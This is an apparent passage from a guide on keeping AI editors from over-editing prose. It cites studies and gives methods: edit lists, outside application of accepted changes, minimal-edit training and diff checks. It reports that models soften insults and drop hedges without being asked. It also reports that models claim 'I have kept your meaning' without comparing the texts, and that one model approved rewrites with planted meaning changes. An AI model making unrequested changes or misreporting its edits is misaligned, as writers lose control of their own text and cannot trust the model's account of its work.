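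**A writer can list the features to keep.** The closest test on prose is in Yang and Wang's *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026). They were studying programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, and needed rewritten paragraphs that made exactly the same claims as the originals. They told GPT-6 Luna to keep every hedge and intensifier "exactly as written" and gave examples, including "may", "suggests", "significantly" and "first". A program then compared numbers, citations and equations, and another model judged whether the meaning and the strength of the claims had stayed the same.

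Even with the list in the request, only 70.5 per cent of 4,712 edited paragraphs passed both checks. The request partly caused the failures, because it also asked for paragraphs that would be more convincing to reviewers, and a stronger claim is often more convincing. Yang and Wang didn't test the same request without the list, so it's unclear how much the list helped.

None of the experiments tested a list that included insults or contractions. Naming particular words is still practical because a writer can search the result for "lazy", "might" and "can't" in a few seconds, which isn't possible with an instruction like "keep my voice". The list should also cover things an editor might take for faults, such as deliberate repetition or a sentence fragment.

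### Accepting changes one at a time

**A writer can ask for a numbered list of changes.** Each item gives the original words, the proposed words and the reason for the change, and the writer accepts or rejects it. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an editor with a similar process built in. InkSync shows the model's suggestions as underlined passages in the document until the author accepts or dismisses them.

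The reasons make unrequested changes easier to spot. A reason such as "missing apostrophe" is easy to check, and one such as "more professional" shows that the edit goes beyond grammar. A reason can also be misleading, for example when the model describes a softened insult as an improvement in clarity, so the writer should judge each change by its wording. Asking for the list alone is safer, because a full rewritten text may contain changes missing from the list. The experiments on softening and meaning drift didn't test this method, so its effect on tone is unknown.

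**A writer can keep passages unchanged by applying edits outside the model.** The writer or an ordinary program makes the accepted replacements in the original file, so the model can't alter the rest of the text.

In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe tested a voting method on prose. A program takes the corrections that recur across a model's versions of a sentence and applies them to the original. With Qwen3 8B, a change had to appear in at least seven of eight versions. Precision on the BEA-2019 test rose from 54.8 to 73.8 per cent, and recall fell from 62.9 to 53.7 per cent. On a collection of texts with few errors, Llama 3.1 8B's precision nearly doubled, from 19.8 to 37.9 per cent, but its recall fell by almost half.

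A writer can imitate this by making the same request in three separate chats and keeping the corrections that recur. This protects an insult only if the model varies its replacement. If it changes "lazy" to "weak" in one chat, "disappointing" in another and "incomplete" in the third, no replacement recurs and "lazy" stays. But if it uses "weak" every time, the writer keeps the softer word along with the spelling corrections.

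Replacement commands can also fail. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) includes a small test of a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 64 edits to Wikipedia sentences. This type of model fills in and revises many positions in a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. An ordinary program could apply the model's search-and-replace commands in only 10.9 per cent of cases. The surrounding text survived well, but mainly because most of the edits were never made. Search-and-replace worked far more often in Liu's tests, so this figure is probably weak evidence about current chat models. A failed command also does a writer less harm than a silent rewrite.

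Locking too much text can also leave a document contradicting itself. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a paper on office documents, describes an analyst who wants to correct California's electricity total for January. The workbook, a chart in the slides and the related conclusions all need the new figure, but the source records and the other states' figures must stay the same. Correcting only the workbook would be under-editing, and rewriting the source records would be over-editing. The same problem occurs in prose when a writer changes "three delays" to "four delays" in the first paragraph but has locked a conclusion that still mentions three. The model should report the conflict and let the writer decide.

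### How much text to edit, and from which version

The evidence from prose supports editing a paragraph at a time, though probably not a sentence at a time. In a pilot, Yang and Wang had a model rewrite whole research papers, and none of the 28 rewrites passed their checks. Some had lost hedges, some had changed how novel the work sounded, and some presented an aim as an achievement. When they switched to single paragraphs, about 70 per cent passed.

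That comparison exaggerates the benefit of short passages, because a whole paper has many more chances to fail. If each edited paragraph has a 75 per cent chance of passing and the chances are independent, a text with ten edited paragraphs passes as a whole with probability

$$0.75^{10}\approx0.06.$$

The clearer advantage of short passages is that one bad paragraph doesn't spoil the others. A paper with 30 edited paragraphs, judged as a whole, would almost never pass, even if the model were no less careful with long texts. A writer who has a whole paper polished in one pass can still check each changed paragraph separately and put back the original wherever the new version fails. Yang and Wang did this and restored a quarter of the 4,616 changed paragraphs.

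Models seem to make extra edits when given very short passages. In Karpo and Chernodub's tests of larger batches, the three strongest models scored best overall with about 15 sentences per request. Those sentences were unrelated, so the best length for connected prose could be different. Very long documents also cause problems, as GPT-5.4's results in the twenty-edit test showed. A long paragraph or a page at a time is a reasonable compromise.

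**A writer can go back to the original for each new round of editing.** Researchers have measured the damage that builds up in prose over a long chain of edits, but they don't appear to have tested this remedy.

The writer keeps one untouched copy of the draft and one working copy that contains only the changes they have accepted. Each new request starts from the working copy, preferably in a new chat, so that the model doesn't build on its earlier rewrites and carry over mistakes the writer has rejected. At the end, the writer compares the working copy with the untouched draft, because comparing it only with the previous version could hide a gradual change.

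### Models trained to change less

With all these methods, the writer has to do the work. Developers could instead train models to make smaller edits, and the experiments on code suggest how.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on programs with planted bugs. With reinforcement learning, a repair that failed the tests received a reward of −0.2. A working repair with an excess of $E$ received

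$$r=0.1-E.$$

A working repair therefore scored worse than a failed one if its excess was above 0.3. The researchers then tested the model on kinds of bug it hadn't seen in training, and it repaired 78.2 per cent of the programs with an average excess of 0.050. When they rewarded working repairs regardless of the size of the edit, the model repaired 73.5 per cent with an average excess of 0.189. The penalty for unnecessary changes made the edits much smaller without making the model worse at finding bugs.

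A model trained to imitate the smallest repairs did less well. It repaired 93 per cent of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 46 per cent of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6 to 17.7 per cent. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 33.2 per cent on that test. It also made smaller edits when given real bugs in Java, a language absent from its training, but repaired only about 7 per cent of them.

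A developer could build a prose version by adding spelling mistakes to correct texts full of insults, hedges and contractions, then rewarding the model for restoring the original exactly. The developer would again know the smallest correct edit, at least for spelling. This wouldn't teach a model to change a text's style on request without losing the meaning, because that task has no single right answer.

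*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* describes how to fine-tune a model to correct grammar with small edits. According to Karpo and Chernodub, its training schedule gradually raised the share of sentences that needed no correction, whereas earlier researchers had often removed such sentences from the training data. A model trained on few correct sentences has little chance to learn when to leave a sentence unchanged. A writer with access to a strong model may not need a specialised one, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, with refined instructions and no special training, nearly matched the best model fine-tuned for this task.

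Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HyperEdit*, aimed at a wider range of editing requests. They added a hypernetwork, a small network that reads the request and the original text and then adjusts some of the main model's internal numbers for that particular edit. They also changed what the model learns from. Normally a model learns equally from every token of the correct result, most of which are simple copies of the original. HyperEdit adds a second term for the tokens that differ:

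$$L=L_{\text{all}}+\lambda L_{\text{changed}}.$$

Here $L$ is the error that training is meant to reduce, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the weight of the second term.

The table gives results on Wikipedia text using Diff-BLEU, which compares the words a model changed with the words in the correct edit. Higher scores are better, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | One request | Several requests in a row |
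|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, without editing training | 0.279 | 0.382 |
| FineEdit-Pro, an earlier editing model | 0.362 | 0.445 |
| HyperEdit, built on Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.353 | 0.467 |

Training for editing clearly helped, but HyperEdit's additions made little difference on prose. Zeng and colleagues describe it as substantially better than FineEdit-Pro at single requests on Wikipedia text, but in their results it was slightly behind on this measure and only slightly ahead on another (0.479 against 0.474). It did slightly better with several requests in a row. Its largest gains were in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents.

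The extra term rewards a model for getting the requested change right but doesn't directly penalise changes elsewhere. Diff-BLEU doesn't measure unrequested changes separately either. They can lower the score, but so can a clumsy version of the requested change. HyperEdit may therefore be better at making requested changes without making fewer unrequested ones.

### Checking the result

A diff is the best place to start, because it marks every insertion and deletion, including those a reader would miss in fluent text. Most word processors can compare two documents this way. If a writer asks for corrections and the diff marks nearly every word of a paragraph, the writer can reject the paragraph and ask again. That is quicker than finding the harmful changes among dozens of harmless ones.

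Where the diff is readable, the length of a marked passage says little about its importance. A deleted "not" matters more than a reordered sentence. For each marked sentence, the writer can put the two versions side by side and compare four things:

- **Claims.** Names, numbers, dates, causes, and who did what.
- **Stance.** Which side the sentence takes, and whether a reader would still know.
- **Certainty.** Words such as "may", "often", "roughly" and "I think", and verbs such as "suggests" that have become "shows".
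- **Force of the criticism.** What the fault is, how serious it sounds, who is to blame and what should happen next.

It also helps to reread the original and look for each point in the new version, because someone who reads only the edited text is unlikely to notice a missing sentence.

Asking the model whether it changed the meaning is a poor way to check. When a chat model writes "I have kept your meaning", it generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of its answer, usually without comparing the two texts. In Kaliutau's experiment, Gemma 4 31B wrote the reworded passages and was also one of the judges. It approved 61 of 77 reworded passages that contained a planted change of meaning, and even with the checklist, it missed more than any other judge. It also approved 34 of 76 passages in which the planted change was the only edit, so the result doesn't show that it favoured its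 own writing.

Gemma was told to keep every fact and qualification apart from the planted change. A review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible further change in 20 of them. The review was small and had only one reviewer, but it suggests that a model can make unrequested changes even when explicitly told not to.

A second model is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. Yang and Wang used GPT-6.1 Sol as their main checker and had Claude Opus 5.5 recheck a sample. Opus rejected 30 items that Sol had approved, and one of the researchers agreed with 13 of those rejections. A model from another company can therefore catch some mistakes that the first one misses, but it also raises many false alarms.

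A writer who asks a model to compare a rewrite with the original should name the kinds of change to look for. Kaliutau's checklist covered facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes. It left out insults and tone, which a writer should add because the small models that Ferrara and colleagues tested often missed softening. The writer can also ask the model to quote both versions of every difference it finds, which makes each one easy to verify. If the model reports no differences, that is still only weak evidence that there are none.

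### The lazy report again

The example below uses the manager's email, with two sentences and two spelling mistakes added so that the model has real errors to correct. The email and both edits are invented.

> Your report is lazy, and you should be embarassed to have sent it. The March figures might be wrong, and you havent given a source for any of them. Send me a proper version by Thursday.

A vague request would be "Polish this email", and a model might return:

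> The report could benefit from further attention. The March figures are incorrect, and sources are needed. Please share a revised version when you have a chance.

A constrained request names the operation, lists what must stay and prevents the model from writing the email again:

> Correct only the spelling, grammar and punctuation in this email. Don't rephrase, reorder, add or remove anything else. Keep "lazy", "might", every contraction, the blame and the deadline. Don't write out the email. Give me a numbered list with the original words, the corrected words and the reason for each correction. If something seems too harsh or unclear, tell me after the list, but don't change it.

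A good answer would contain two corrections:

1. "embarassed" → "embarrassed" (spelling)
2. "havent" → "haven't" (missing apostrophe)

If the list also suggested changing "lazy" to "underdeveloped" for a more professional tone, the manager could reject that change and keep the other two. They would then make the accepted corrections in their own copy and compare it with the draft. The completed check shows both edits.

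| What to compare | Draft | After the vague request | After the two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | None of the March figures has a source | Sources are needed, perhaps only for some figures | Unchanged |
| Stance | The report is unacceptable | The report is usable but could be better | Unchanged |
| Certainty | The figures "might be wrong" | The figures "are incorrect" | Unchanged |
| Force of the criticism | The recipient was lazy and should be embarrassed | Nobody is to blame | Unchanged |
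| What happens next | A proper version by Thursday | A revised version at some point | Unchanged |

The polished email has no spelling mistakes only because it leaves out both words that were misspelled. If the manager later decides that "lazy" is unfair, they can change it to "careless" themselves and leave the rest of the email as it is.
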